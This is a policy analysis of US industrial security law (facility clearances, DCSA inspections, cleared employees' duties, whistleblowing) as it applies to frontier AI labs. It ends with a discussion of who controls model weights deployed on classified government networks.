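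The government can also put pressure on a company through individual managers, because the company's three security officials must keep their own clearances. Industry representatives at the NISPPAC meeting complained that they had received no formal guidance on executive orders since January 2025 that removed clearances from former senior intelligence officials on company boards. If such a person chaired the board of a cleared company, the company would probably have to replace them. Individuals have some protection, because the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a legal body inside the Pentagon, is responsible for due process before the department denies or revokes a contractor employee's clearance. Section 117.9 provides no hearing or appeal for the company itself.

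DCSA rarely uses its strongest powers. Jones reports 24 invalidations and no revocations in the 2025 fiscal year, or about one invalidation for every 500 cleared facilities. These totals don't measure how often a warning alone made a company comply. Even a short invalidation could ruin a contractor that depends on classified work. Frontier labs have other customers and investors, so losing a clearance would hurt them much less, unless their government business grows far beyond the sums in the public contracts.

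### Britain's Facility Security Clearance

Britain has a similar scheme, formerly called List X. It covered companies that held government material classified Secret or above on their own premises. Approval applied to particular sites, whereas in the United States it applies to the whole company. Under the List X model, a British lab whose staff saw such material only at government sites would need vetting for those staff but no clearance for its offices.

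The UK Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notices (ISNs)* (2025) record that the ministry added policy and guidance on the Facility Security Clearance in January 2023. That month it also issued a notice on "security aspects letters", which tell a contractor which parts of a job are classified. In March 2023 it added a requirement that defence contractors report all security incidents affecting defence-related classified material.

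### Which labs have clearances

American companies may not use a facility clearance in advertising or promotion, so a lab that doesn't mention one may still have one. They may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, but these ads don't show which company sponsors the work. Agencies can request a limited clearance for a single contract, and DCSA confirms its existence only to the agency that asked for it.

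OpenAI or one of its subsidiaries probably has a facility clearance. The evidence is fairly strong but indirect. The company says that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work on its classified Pentagon work, and their employer would normally need a facility clearance before they could see classified information. This is not proof, because the NISPOM leaves agencies free to give named individuals access outside the industrial security program.

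Being one of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements is weaker evidence of a clearance. Some were still settling terms at the time, and a lab can supply its model through a cleared host. The evidence is stronger for cloud providers, because DCSA must clear any of their own facilities where they run a Level 6 service. But a clearance for Google's cloud business, for example, would not show that Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, also has one.

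## What government inspectors may examine at a cleared company

A company with a facility clearance must let officials inspect it or lose the clearance. DCSA calls these inspections security reviews and uses them to check that the company is protecting classified information and following the NISPOM. Section 117.7 (eCFR, *Procedures*) contains the main inspection powers, and section 117.8 adds reporting duties and government access after a cyberattack.

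### How a security review works

DCSA decides what a review covers and how often to hold one. It usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced. The Department of Defense set a baseline in a manual for its own officials. DCSA should hold the first review within 15 months of the clearance, then one every 12 months if the company holds classified material or operates under a foreign-ownership agreement, and every 18 months otherwise. DCSA can hold a review earlier or later depending on the risk, and an agency can request an early one if it thinks its secrets are in danger.

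A typical review has five steps:

1. Inspectors hold an opening briefing with the company. The review should normally end within 30 days of it.
2. They check records, including the list of key managers, exclusion resolutions, training and subcontracts, and whether the company has corrected earlier faults.
3. They interview employees and examine how the company uses its classified computers. The manual makes these two tasks the focus of the review.
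4. They discuss how an adversary might reach the company's people or information, and whether its defences would work.
5. They announce a rating at a closing briefing, and give the security officer a written list of weaknesses.

Inspectors may also check how the company handles controlled unclassified information, but only if a classified contract covers such information and DCSA has already told the company what standards it will apply.

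### Ratings and the consequences of a bad one

The five ratings are superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal and unsatisfactory. According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, 99% of facilities are in "general conformity" with the rules, which guarantees them at least a satisfactory rating.

A marginal rating means a serious weakness could eventually expose classified information. DCSA tells the contracting agencies and returns within 120 days. An unsatisfactory rating means the company has lost, or is about to lose, its ability to protect secrets, and DCSA returns within 30 days. If the company refuses to fix the problem, or has consistently failed to protect secrets, DCSA may invalidate or revoke its clearance.

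These definitions all concern the protection of classified information, so an official who wanted to punish a lab for its usage policy would find a bad rating harder to justify than a decision under the vaguer "unacceptable risk" test for holding a clearance. The top rating, "superior", is more subjective because it also requires a company to "foster a spirit of cooperation within the security community". That gives a lab some reason to be more open with officials than the rules require, especially since contracting agencies can ask DCSA about good ratings.

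### How far "all areas and receptacles" extends

During a review, inspectors may examine employees and "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor". Read literally, this covers every building the company controls, including a data centre that has never held classified material. Inspectors may also look inside containers that are not approved for classified material, as long as a company representative is present. This makes sense because an inspector who opened only the approved safes would miss a classified document in a desk drawer.

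The clause does not cover premises that only an excluded parent controls, because such a parent is not a "contractor" under the eCFR definitions. The Pentagon's manual still directs DCSA to review excluded parents alongside their subsidiaries, and to visit them when it has identified a risk that merits it. The manual binds only officials, but a parent that turned inspectors away could put its subsidiary's clearance at risk.

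A second limit comes from the security agreement between a cleared company and the government. The standard agreement gives the Department of Defense the right to review, at reasonable intervals, the "procedures, methods, and facilities" that the company uses to comply with the NISPOM (Department of Defense, 2020). A commercial data centre with no part in classified work would not obviously count as such a facility.

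A lab could not confidently rely on that narrower wording, because the same agreement incorporates the NISPOM, including the broad clause. The government can also revise the NISPOM when it decides that national security requires a change, and the revised rule then applies to the company. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but its terms continue as long as the company holds classified information.

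It is also unclear whether a server is a "receptacle". The NISPOM refers to the "interior space" of containers, which suggests cupboards and briefcases rather than computer files. The most plausible reading is that inspectors could ask to walk through a cleared lab's server hall. The clause is a weak basis for reading files on an unclassified server, and it does not mention copying.

### The duty to cooperate

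Cleared companies must also cooperate with federal agencies during reviews, investigations into the protection of classified information, and background investigations of individuals. The duty covers former employees, consultants and visitors as well as current staff. The investigators may be contractors if they have official credentials.

The company must allow private interviews and provide personnel and security files, supervisors' files, and records that bear on insider threats. These include records held by its cybersecurity and human resources departments, even if it stores them elsewhere. At an AI lab, cybersecurity records could show which model files an engineer opened and when, and how the lab divides access to its weights.

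These powers mainly concern people, and model weights are not records about individuals. But the list of duties ends with "other necessary assistance", which section 117.7 does not define. An investigator might ask a lab to explain how its storage system works to help interpret an access log. A demand for the weights would be much harder to justify as assistance with a background investigation.

Employees can also contact the government without going through management. Companies must tell all staff about federal hotlines for reporting security problems. The hotlines are meant to let employees report without fear of reprisal.

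### What a company must report

Officials also learn a lot without visiting. Under eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, a cleared company must promptly send the FBI a written report of any "actual, probable, or possible" espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activity at any of its locations, with a copy to DCSA. The duty extends beyond classified information, so a lab would have to report a suspected attempt by a foreign agent to steal weights from its commercial data centre.

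Reports to DCSA cover many other events:

- **Staff:** information that casts doubt on a cleared employee's character or reliability, other than rumour, and any employee's decision to give up classified work, with the reason.
- **Approaches:** attempts by anyone, of any nationality, to get unauthorised access to secrets or draw information out of a cleared employee.
- **Losses:** any confirmed loss or exposure of classified information, followed by a final report that names those responsible and describes any disciplinary action.
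- **Business partners:** signs that a subcontractor or prime contractor cannot protect secrets.

Changes of ownership and control are also reportable, and cleared employees have personal reporting duties of their own.

A cleared company must report why an employee gives up classified work, which could matter to safety researchers. If an engineer left a classified project because of how the military was using a model, the company would have to tell DCSA why. The duty to report on business partners could affect a lab that supplies its model through a cleared cloud provider. If both have clearances and one is the other's subcontractor, each must report security failings it notices in the other.

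A company must also inspect itself at least once a year. It writes a formal report on what it found and how it dealt with any problems, and keeps the report available to DCSA until after the next review. Each year the senior management official certifies to DCSA that the company has carried out the inspection and taken appropriate corrective action. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) reminded companies in May that the self-inspection must cover their insider-threat programme, which DCSA also assesses. Inspectors therefore start with the company's own account of its weaknesses. However, an honest account of its classified work need not mention the storage of commercial weights.

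### Forensic access after a cyberattack

Section 117.8 also gives the Pentagon access to a company's equipment after some cyberattacks. This power applies only to companies that have both a facility clearance and classified Pentagon contracts. If someone attacks a system approved for classified work, the company must immediately describe the method used, provide a sample of any malicious software it has isolated, and summarise the Pentagon information that may be at risk. If asked, it must then give Pentagon personnel access to any further equipment or information they need for forensic analysis.

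The company has to provide this access only so that the Pentagon can find out whether information created by or for the department was taken and, if so, which information. Suppose thieves stole a lab's commercial weights from a system that had never held Pentagon information. The lab would have to tell the FBI if it suspected espionage, but this clause would not entitle the Pentagon to examine the servers.

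If a lab trained a version of its model under a Pentagon contract, the weights could count as information created for the department, which would give investigators grounds to examine the machines that held them. If investigators copied a server's entire disk while looking for something else, the copy could also include weights. The clause grants "access" without specifying whether officials may take copies or what they must do with unrelated files.

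A lab may have to report some attacks on its unclassified systems even if it has no clearance, because the reporting rules depend on the contract. The Department of Defense (2016) extended mandatory reporting to every type of agreement with defence companies, including the "other transaction" type used for the four labs' 2025 prototype deals. The duty covers attacks that affect protected defence information, the systems that hold it, or a company's ability to provide critical operational support.

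The exact contract terms may have changed since the NISPOM, which cites a particular clause of the Pentagon's purchasing rules. In July, the department's head of contracting policy issued revised text for the information-security part of those rules (Tenaglia, 2026).

### One cleared office and an uncleared cluster

Suppose a lab holds a facility clearance in its own name and has a classified Pentagon contract. It keeps its classified papers and computers in one office suite. It stores its model weights on its own commercial computing cluster, which is not approved for classified information.

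| Power | In the office suite | At the cluster | Copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security review | Examine rooms, safes and classified computers; interview staff | Examine rooms and cabinets, if "all areas" has its literal meaning | No stated power |
| Duty to cooperate | Request personnel and security files | Request relevant access records, such as those of a person under investigation | Not among the records listed |
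| Mandatory reports | Receive reports of lost secrets and concerns about cleared staff | Receive reports of suspected espionage or sabotage | None; the lab supplies a written account |
| Forensic access | Examine equipment after a reportable attack | The same, if Pentagon information may have been taken from it | Unclear if the weights are on a disk that investigators need |

The lab could reduce its exposure to inspection by clearing only a subsidiary and leaving the cluster with the parent. If the lab rented the cluster, it would be less clear whether inspectors could examine it. The landlord would control the building while the lab controlled the files, and "under the control of the contractor" could refer to either kind of control. If the landlord were a cleared cloud provider, DCSA could also review the landlord.

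Inspectors would most likely take an interest in the cluster because of an accidental "data spill", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. An engineer might cause one by copying a classified prompt onto the cluster while trying to reproduce a fault. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (2026), spills made up nearly 60% of the violations DCSA documented in fiscal year 2025.

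If classified information spilled onto the cluster that holds a lab's weights, the lab would have to investigate and report it. The lab could no longer argue that the cluster had nothing to do with classified information, and DCSA would have a legitimate reason to check that the material was gone. A cautious lab would therefore keep staff who handle classified information from moving any text, logs or test results to that cluster.

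### How often inspectors come

DCSA carries out far fewer reviews than its own baseline requires. It completed 4,634 in the 2025 fiscal year and, according to GAO, conducts less than 40% of required inspections. DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security that year, up from 403 the year before, but only 329 were in the field.

DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses for every year a review is late. In 2023 DCSA asked for several hundred more staff, including 230 inspectors and 164 computer-security specialists. Two years later, Pentagon officials said they had not adopted any of its proposals.

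A frontier lab would probably get more attention than the average contractor. DCSA ranks facilities with a tool that combines 17 indicators of risk, and it gives weight to technologies that foreign adversaries want. But a lab whose staff did all their classified work elsewhere might get less attention if it had no foreign-ownership problem. DCSA assigns such companies to a national centre, which oversees about 5,000 facilities and had 11 civilian employees and 47 contractors in June 2025. DCSA officials in all 12 of GAO's focus groups criticised the centre for problems including too few staff and limited effectiveness.

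The centre planned to increase its remote reviews from 100 in the 2025 fiscal year to between 800 and 1,200 in 2026. DCSA (2021) told contractors that remote reviews use the same rating process as other reviews. However, an inspector working remotely can't walk through a server hall or open a cabinet. The centre also produces "continuous monitoring" alerts about companies between reviews, though its managers told GAO that they struggle to measure the results. Neither section 117.7 nor section 117.8 requires a company to give DCSA a live feed from its network.

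The 12- and 18-month baseline may not last much longer. In August 2026 the Pentagon gave GAO a plan to revise the timetable for reviews according to risk and to finish a wider plan for managing its staff shortage by September 2027. All four of GAO's recommendations remained open. DCSA is also spending about $163 million on a new data system, due in the 2028 fiscal year, that should give officials a shared picture of risk across the defence industry. A pilot called Operation Torch would pass more review tasks to contractor personnel. At the March NISPPAC meeting, a speaker introduced "NISP 2.0", an effort to modernise the whole programme.

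### Whether inspectors would look at weights

One objection is that inspectors check procedures and have little reason or skill to examine a model, and the figures mostly support this. Of the 1,032 weaknesses still open in September 2025, 22% concerned procedures, 20% training and briefings, and 16% decisions about who may see classified information. Only 11% concerned the security of information systems. An overstretched inspector with training records to check is unlikely to ask for a model file.

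Inspectors' lack of a clear legal power to copy model weights protects a lab more than any lack of expertise does. DCSA's review teams can include computer-security specialists as well as general inspectors. They may know little about machine learning, but they don't need to understand a model to copy the file that contains it.

Inspectors can also learn useful information about a lab's model weights without opening the file. Their job includes working out what an adversary would want from a company and how the adversary might get it, and at an AI lab the weights are an obvious target. A thorough discussion could cover where the lab stores them, which employees can reach them and which defences are weak. The lab might get good advice, but officials would learn a good deal about how to reach the weights, as would anyone who stole DCSA's notes.

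## What cleared employees owe the government

Security reviews apply to the company, but each cleared employee also has personal obligations, some of them lifelong. Employees must keep the government's secrets and tell officials a good deal about their own lives. They have very little duty to tell officials their employer's secrets, although they may reveal some when they answer investigators or report on colleagues.

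### The nondisclosure agreement

The nondisclosure agreement that cleared employees sign is usually Standard Form 312. The signer promises never to reveal classified information to anyone who lacks authority to receive it, and to check with an authorised official if unsure whether information is classified. These promises still apply after the signer's job and clearance end, unless the government releases the signer in writing. The government can also claim any money the signer makes from a forbidden disclosure. Nearly 5 million people had clearances when the government revised the form in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*.

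Criminal law supports the agreement. Under section 793 of the federal criminal code, part of the Espionage Act, someone who gives national defence information to a person not entitled to it can go to prison for up to ten years. Disclosing communications intelligence also carries a maximum of ten years, and knowingly keeping classified documents in an unauthorised place carries a maximum of five years.

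The agreement and these laws protect the government's information. They do not cover a lab's unclassified weights or training methods, and they do not require an engineer to describe either to an official.

### Review before publication

People with access to compartmented intelligence sign an agreement, in addition to Standard Form 312, to submit any writing that might draw on that intelligence for government review, for life. Standard Form 312 alone does not require employees to submit everything they write. Courts enforce the review agreements strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not argue in that case that the book contained classified information.

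Companies also need approval before they publish even unclassified information about a classified contract. This could delay or block a lab's safety paper about how its model failed in military use. Research unrelated to the contract doesn't need this approval.

### What employees report about themselves

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017) lists what cleared people must report, and the NISPOM applies it to contractors' staff. The duties increase with the level of clearance, as DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid* shows:

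| Subject | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Private foreign travel | Yes | Yes |
| Close or continuing ties to foreign nationals | Yes | Yes |
| Arrests, serious debts, and treatment for alcohol or drug problems | Yes | Yes |
| Journalists who seek classified information | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign property, businesses and bank accounts | No | Yes |
| Marriage, cohabiting partners and foreign roommates | No | Yes |
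| Unusual gains of $10,000 or more | No | Yes |

The list doesn't cover an employer's products, but some items could lead to many reports at an AI lab. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who made a large profit by selling shares in the lab might have to report it. Cleared employees must also report close friendships with foreign colleagues, including each friend's name, citizenship and occupation. Officials could therefore learn about uncleared researchers who never agreed to any vetting. Casual contact is exempt, and agencies set their own rules for contacts that are part of the job.

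Directive 3 normally requires approval before a private trip abroad, but lets agencies relax this requirement. Contractors' employees report their travel to their company's security officer. Companies that use a bulk-upload tool pass the reports on to DCSA at least every 30 days, according to the agency's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*. So a report could reach DCSA after the traveller is home, which suggests that the agency does not approve every trip individually.

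### How officials decide who is trustworthy

Officials called adjudicators judge employees by the 13 guidelines in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017), which cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, debts, drug use and the handling of protected information. They must consider the whole person and resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

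Several guidelines could affect AI researchers in particular. Agencies cannot clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. Relatives abroad can raise a concern, as can outside work, even unpaid, for an organisation that publishes analysis of defence or "protected technology". A safety researcher who volunteers at an AI policy institute should therefore ask the security office first. If the office finds no conflict of interest, that counts in the researcher's favour.

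Under the guidelines, releasing an employer's secrets also counts against an employee, because "protected information" includes proprietary information as well as government secrets. Breaking a written promise to an employer can raise a concern too. An engineer who gives an official a lab's trade secrets without permission therefore formally puts their clearance at risk, although an agency seems very unlikely to revoke a clearance over information it received itself.

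Vetting is the main exception. An employee who refuses to give "full, frank, and truthful answers to lawful questions" during vetting will normally lose the clearance or fail to get one. The duty covers questions relevant to deciding whether someone is trustworthy. An investigator could reasonably ask what an engineer works on and why they left a project, and honest answers might reveal something about the lab. A question about the size of the lab's next training run would be much harder to connect to anyone's trustworthiness.

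### Reporting on colleagues

Under Directive 3, cleared employees must also report certain behaviour by other cleared people. The list includes crime, alcohol abuse, unexplained wealth, refusal to follow security rules, and any mental health problem that might affect a person's ability to protect secrets. The last and broadest category is "any activity that raises doubts" about whether a colleague should keep a clearance. The directive does not require anyone to report on uncleared colleagues.

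The duty to report can expose the employer's secrets. Suppose an engineer sees a cleared colleague copy the weights of an unreleased model onto a personal laptop. The copying is a security concern under Directive 4, so the engineer should report it. A useful report would describe what the colleague took and how, so officials might learn that the model exists and that the lab's controls on it are weak.

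The company can limit this, because reports usually go through its own security officer. FISWG, a Florida group for contractors' security staff, says a company's written procedures must explain how employees report concerns about cleared colleagues to that officer. The officer can leave out technical details that DCSA does not need, but cannot withhold the adverse information.

The broad category could also affect employees who disagree with their lab's military work. Objecting to a contract is not a refusal to follow security rules, but a hostile colleague or manager might present it as a reason to doubt the employee. The company must not report rumours, but the NISPOM cites court decisions that shield companies from defamation claims over reports they are required to make (eCFR). This protects honest reporting but also makes unfair reports harder to challenge.

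### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years, but it now mostly relies on continuous vetting, in which computers repeatedly check criminal, financial and other records. In May 2026 DCSA ended periodic reinvestigations for contractor staff enrolled in the system and required them to update their questionnaires every five years, according to Smith (2026), in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*.

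The checks produce about 1.13 new alerts needing action per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a recruitment site. At that rate, a lab with 200 cleared employees would generate about nine alerts a year. Jamison (2026) reported in September that contractors had complained about how DCSA handles alerts and asked for more data (*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). DCSA is also trying to use AI for what one official called "little tiny decisions" in background checks, and sends the results to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

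Continuous vetting checks records about individuals and does not search the company's research files, so officials learn more about those individuals than about the lab. However, findings from a lab's own insider-threat programme can also end up in reports to the government.

### A warning the engineer can't pass on

Suppose a cleared engineer learns in a classified briefing that a foreign intelligence service can break into the software that stores the lab's weights. The colleagues who run the software have no clearances. The engineer can't tell them about the warning or give a hint that reveals it, because the warning is classified even though the weights aren't.

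The engineer can tell cleared managers who have a need-to-know. One of them should be the senior management official, whom the NISPOM requires to make decisions based on classified threat reporting. That official could order the storage team to replace the software without explaining why. This works best when there is an ordinary reason to give, such as an overdue upgrade. If the official told the team to remove one named product overnight, they would probably guess the reason.

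The lab could also ask the agency for an unclassified version of the warning, or for permission to brief the person who runs the storage system. It may have to do so if only a subsidiary has a clearance and the uncleared parent holds the weights, because the subsidiary's manager may have no authority over the parent's computers. The agency would then have leverage over the lab, even if it only wanted to protect its source, because it would know about a security flaw and control when the lab could learn enough to fix it.

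### An official asks about an unreleased model

Suppose that, over coffee, an official asks an engineer embedded with a military command what the lab's next model can do. The engineer has no duty to answer. Standard Form 312 does not cover the lab's secrets, Directive 3 does not require reports about products, and the question is not part of anyone's vetting.

The engineer's contract with the lab probably forbids answering the official's question. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence solely to report or help investigate a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover answering an official who is just curious. The engineer should refer the official to the company, and should not make up an answer, because lying to a federal official can be a crime.

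If the official claims the question is part of a security investigation, the engineer can ask for credentials, ask how the question bears on a clearance, and consult a lawyer. Under Directive 4, relying on legal advice is a mitigating factor if the person cooperates fully once they know they must.

Refusing may still be awkward, because the official may work for the customer that decides whether the engineer stays on the project, and the engineer may want to seem helpful. Labs can reduce this pressure by naming one person to handle such requests. They also have formal channels for sharing information. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon planned a working group of leaders from labs, cloud providers and its own staff to discuss emerging AI capabilities. A lab can decide in advance what its representative will say there, which gives it much more control than it has over an engineer's casual conversations.

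### Who can take a clearance away

The government decides whether an employee keeps a clearance, and when it suspends or revokes one, the company must cut off access immediately. The company can also end an employee's access when the work no longer requires it.

Contractors' employees have a right to a hearing in most Pentagon clearance cases. That right stems from a lawsuit by William Greene, an engineer who lost his clearance and then his job at a defence company, partly because of statements by people he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised that procedure. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that still governs these cases.

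The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets out the process:

1. The government sends the employee a statement of reasons.
2. The employee answers in writing and can ask for a hearing.
3. An administrative judge decides the case.
4. Either side can take the decision to an appeal board inside the Pentagon.

Employees can win clearance cases. In one, a judge approved access to sensitive information for someone with ties to Afghanistan, despite the government's concerns about foreign influence (Department of Defense, 2017). But cases can be slow. In another, nearly three years passed between the application and the statement of reasons (Department of Defense, 2018). The judge ruled against that applicant, who had tried to beat a polygraph test and released sensitive information.

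Some decisions fall outside this process. An employee can't appeal the withdrawal of a temporary clearance, which new staff may rely on while investigators finish their work. The agencies that own compartmented intelligence and special access programs decide who may see them. A customer can also decide it no longer needs a particular engineer. Presidents have bypassed the process too, as in the recent orders against former intelligence officials.

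Courts offer little help in clearance disputes because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base who lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record and a past drinking problem. He appealed to the tribunal that hears federal employees' cases. The Supreme Court held that the tribunal could not review the merits of the Navy's decision. It reasoned that the president controls access to national security secrets, and that outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess predictions about whom to trust.

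Egan was a federal employee, but courts have applied the same reasoning to contractors' staff. Courts can sometimes review whether an agency followed its own procedures or violated the Constitution, although the extent of this review is disputed. They will rarely decide that an agency was wrong about someone. An engineer whose job requires a clearance therefore depends heavily on officials' good opinion. A frontier lab can reduce this dependence by guaranteeing a comparable job that doesn't require a clearance, but a company that does only classified work may not be able to offer one.

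### Whistleblowing

Cleared employees can report wrongdoing without breaking their nondisclosure agreements if they use approved routes. The 2013 version of Standard Form 312 states that it does not override existing rights to report to Congress or an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Anyone reporting classified information must still make sure the recipient is authorised to receive it.

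A federal law also forbids Pentagon contractors to punish employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or serious dangers to public safety connected with a contract. Employees can report to Congress, an inspector general or certain managers at their own company, among others. This law has several gaps for lab staff:

- **Intelligence work:** it excludes disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities. Staff on those contracts have separate protections and a route to Congress through an inspector general.
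- **Type of agreement:** it covers contractors and grantees, and it is unclear whether that includes a lab working under an "other transaction" agreement.
- **Lawful uses:** if the military uses a model in a way that is legal but breaks the lab's published policy, the employee may have nothing that qualifies as wrongdoing.

Another law bars officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected report. The employee can appeal within the executive branch but can't ask a court to review the result. None of these laws permits an employee to give classified evidence to a journalist or to uncleared members of the lab's board. A safety researcher could therefore be legally able to alert a congressional committee but not the people who run the lab.

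### Which lab staff have clearances

OpenAI's post about its Pentagon work does not specify how many engineers and safety researchers are cleared, or whether the researchers also work on unreleased commercial models. If they do, they know both government secrets and the lab's most valuable ones.

Cleared staff are probably a small share of a frontier lab's workforce. Under the NISPOM, a company may request clearances only for the minimum number of people its classified work requires and may not build a "cache of cleared employees". A lab therefore can't clear its whole security team just in case a classified warning arrives.

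The rules also restrict access by citizenship. A non-citizen can get limited access only in rare cases, when the person has unusual skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable U.S. citizen is readily available. Even then, the person cannot see Top Secret or intelligence information. A non-citizen who is a lab's leading expert on a model may therefore be unable to join the team that supports it on a classified network.

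## Where the weights sit when a model runs on classified networks

Cleared engineers who support a model on a classified network work with a copy that most of their colleagues can't access. Whether the government has custody of that copy depends mainly on who administers the machine it's on. Companies and agencies have published little about these arrangements. The two best-documented cases are Anthropic's Claude, because a lawsuit revealed some of the details, and OpenAI's o3, which runs on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons lab.

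### From the lab to the classified network

Several parties handle the weights file on its way to the classified network, and the lab is much less likely to notice an extra copy once it has given the file to someone else.

| Step | Who could copy the weights | Who would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the release copy | Lab staff with access to the file | The lab, from its own logs |
| Moving it onto the network | Couriers, and the staff who scan and load the drives | The lab up to the handover, then the host |
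| Authorising the system | Nobody new, since officials review documents | Not applicable |
| Running and backing up the model | The host's administrators | The host, if nobody has tampered with its logs |
| Updating it | The same people, who now have a newer file | The same as above |
| Removing it | Anyone who kept a backup | Possibly nobody |

The release copy is the version of the weights that the lab is willing to hand over, and it can differ from the public model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that the Pentagon has used since March 2025. The court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* says that Claude Gov has different safeguards from the civilian models and can analyse documents marked Top Secret. Anthropic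 told an appeals court that the Pentagon can test its models before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Officials can run such tests by sending questions to the model, without receiving the weights.

The copy then has to reach a network with no ordinary internet connection. Staff can carry it in on drives or send it through a guarded one-way gateway. In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The AI lab and the host can check that nobody altered the weights on the way by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of the file changes. Matching hashes don't show whether someone copied the weights. Security staff normally treat a drive as classified once it has been connected to a classified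 machine, so the AI lab may not get its drive back.

If a contractor runs the system, section 117.18 of the NISPOM (eCFR) requires the government to authorise it before it handles classified information. An office within DCSA makes that decision for Pentagon contractors. The contractor writes a security plan, implements and assesses the controls, and has an employee certify in writing that they work. The application may also include risk assessments, configuration plans and agreements about connections to other systems. DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)* states that the approved plan is the basis for all future inspections. Officials learn in detail how the contractor has built and protected the system that holds the weights, but section 117.18 does not require the contractor to give them the weights themselves.

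The default level of protection fits AI models poorly. Unless the contract says otherwise, a contractor plans for moderate confidentiality but low integrity, meaning relatively weak protection against unauthorised changes. Someone who altered a model's weights could change its advice in ways that users might not notice for a long time. An agency that relies on a model should ask for stronger integrity protection than the default.

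Section 117.18 doesn't cover systems that an agency runs for itself; the agency's own officials authorise those. On 12 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that changed the cybersecurity rules for the government's most sensitive systems and expanded the NSA's authority, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026).

Once the model is running, the server's administrators can copy it more easily than anyone else. An administrator with full control of an ordinary server can read its files and the memory that holds the weights. Administrators also make backups, which may include the whole model. An improper copy could look like routine maintenance in the logs.

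Contractors must monitor what users do on classified systems and give only privileged users access to the logs. These rules don't entitle the lab that supplied the model to see the logs. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the tool can't block anything and that Anthropic can't see the scores. So Anthropic presumably can't see who has opened or copied the weights either.

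Updating the model means sending a new file along the same route. The contractor must identify changes that affect security, and some may require a new authorisation, so officials can delay an update. The host may keep the old version in case the new one fails.

Removal is the hardest step for a lab to check. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Anthropic's chief executive had already offered to help with the transition. But an agency can stop using a model without deleting it, and a lab with no access to the host's machines has to rely on the host's word that every copy, including backups, is gone.

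### Who runs the machine

Labs can put a model on a classified network in four main ways, which differ in who has administrator control.

| Host | Usual administrators | Government custody |
|---|---|---|
| A cleared company between the lab and the agency | That company's cleared staff | Only if agency staff also have administrator rights |
| A classified cloud run by the model's developer | The developer's cleared staff | Unlikely |
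| A disconnected system on government premises | Vendor or agency staff | Likely in practice, since the agency controls the building |
| A government supercomputer | Government staff or the contractor that runs the site | Yes |

### Claude through Palantir and Amazon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, reported that Palantir and Amazon Web Services hosted it on their software platforms and cloud services. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks.

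The lawsuit was partly about who controlled Claude once it was running in a national security system. When the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk, it relied on the idea that the company still had backdoor access to the model at that point. The government later backed away from this, and in August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare are therefore only contract terms. The company can't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

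Anthropic doesn't control the deployed copy, but the government may not either. It is unclear whether agency staff have administrator accounts on the machines. If they do, the government shares custody with Palantir and Amazon. Otherwise, only the two companies have custody.

Anthropic still went through vetting even though it used a partner. DCSA gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month process, and the clearance let it support classified projects itself.

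German also describes a design that keeps secrets out of the weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, an agency's documents stay in a separate, secure library. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds relevant passages that the analyst is allowed to see and gives them to the model with the question. Many of these systems erase the exchange when the session ends. The weights don't change, so someone who stole only the weights would get the lab's model but none of the agency's documents. Training a model on those documents, however, could put the secrets into the weights.

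### Vendor clouds and disconnected systems

A company that develops models and also runs a classified cloud can host its own weights. Google, which has both Gemini and a cloud business, is an obvious candidate. Its cleared staff could administer the machines while officials had only user accounts. Of the four arrangements, this one does the most to keep the weights from the government, although officials would still see the security plan and could inspect the building.

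OpenAI says it runs and updates its own safety filters on the Pentagon's networks. If so, it must have some continuing access to the system, either directly or through the cloud provider, and would have considerably more control over its deployed models than Anthropic has over Claude Gov.

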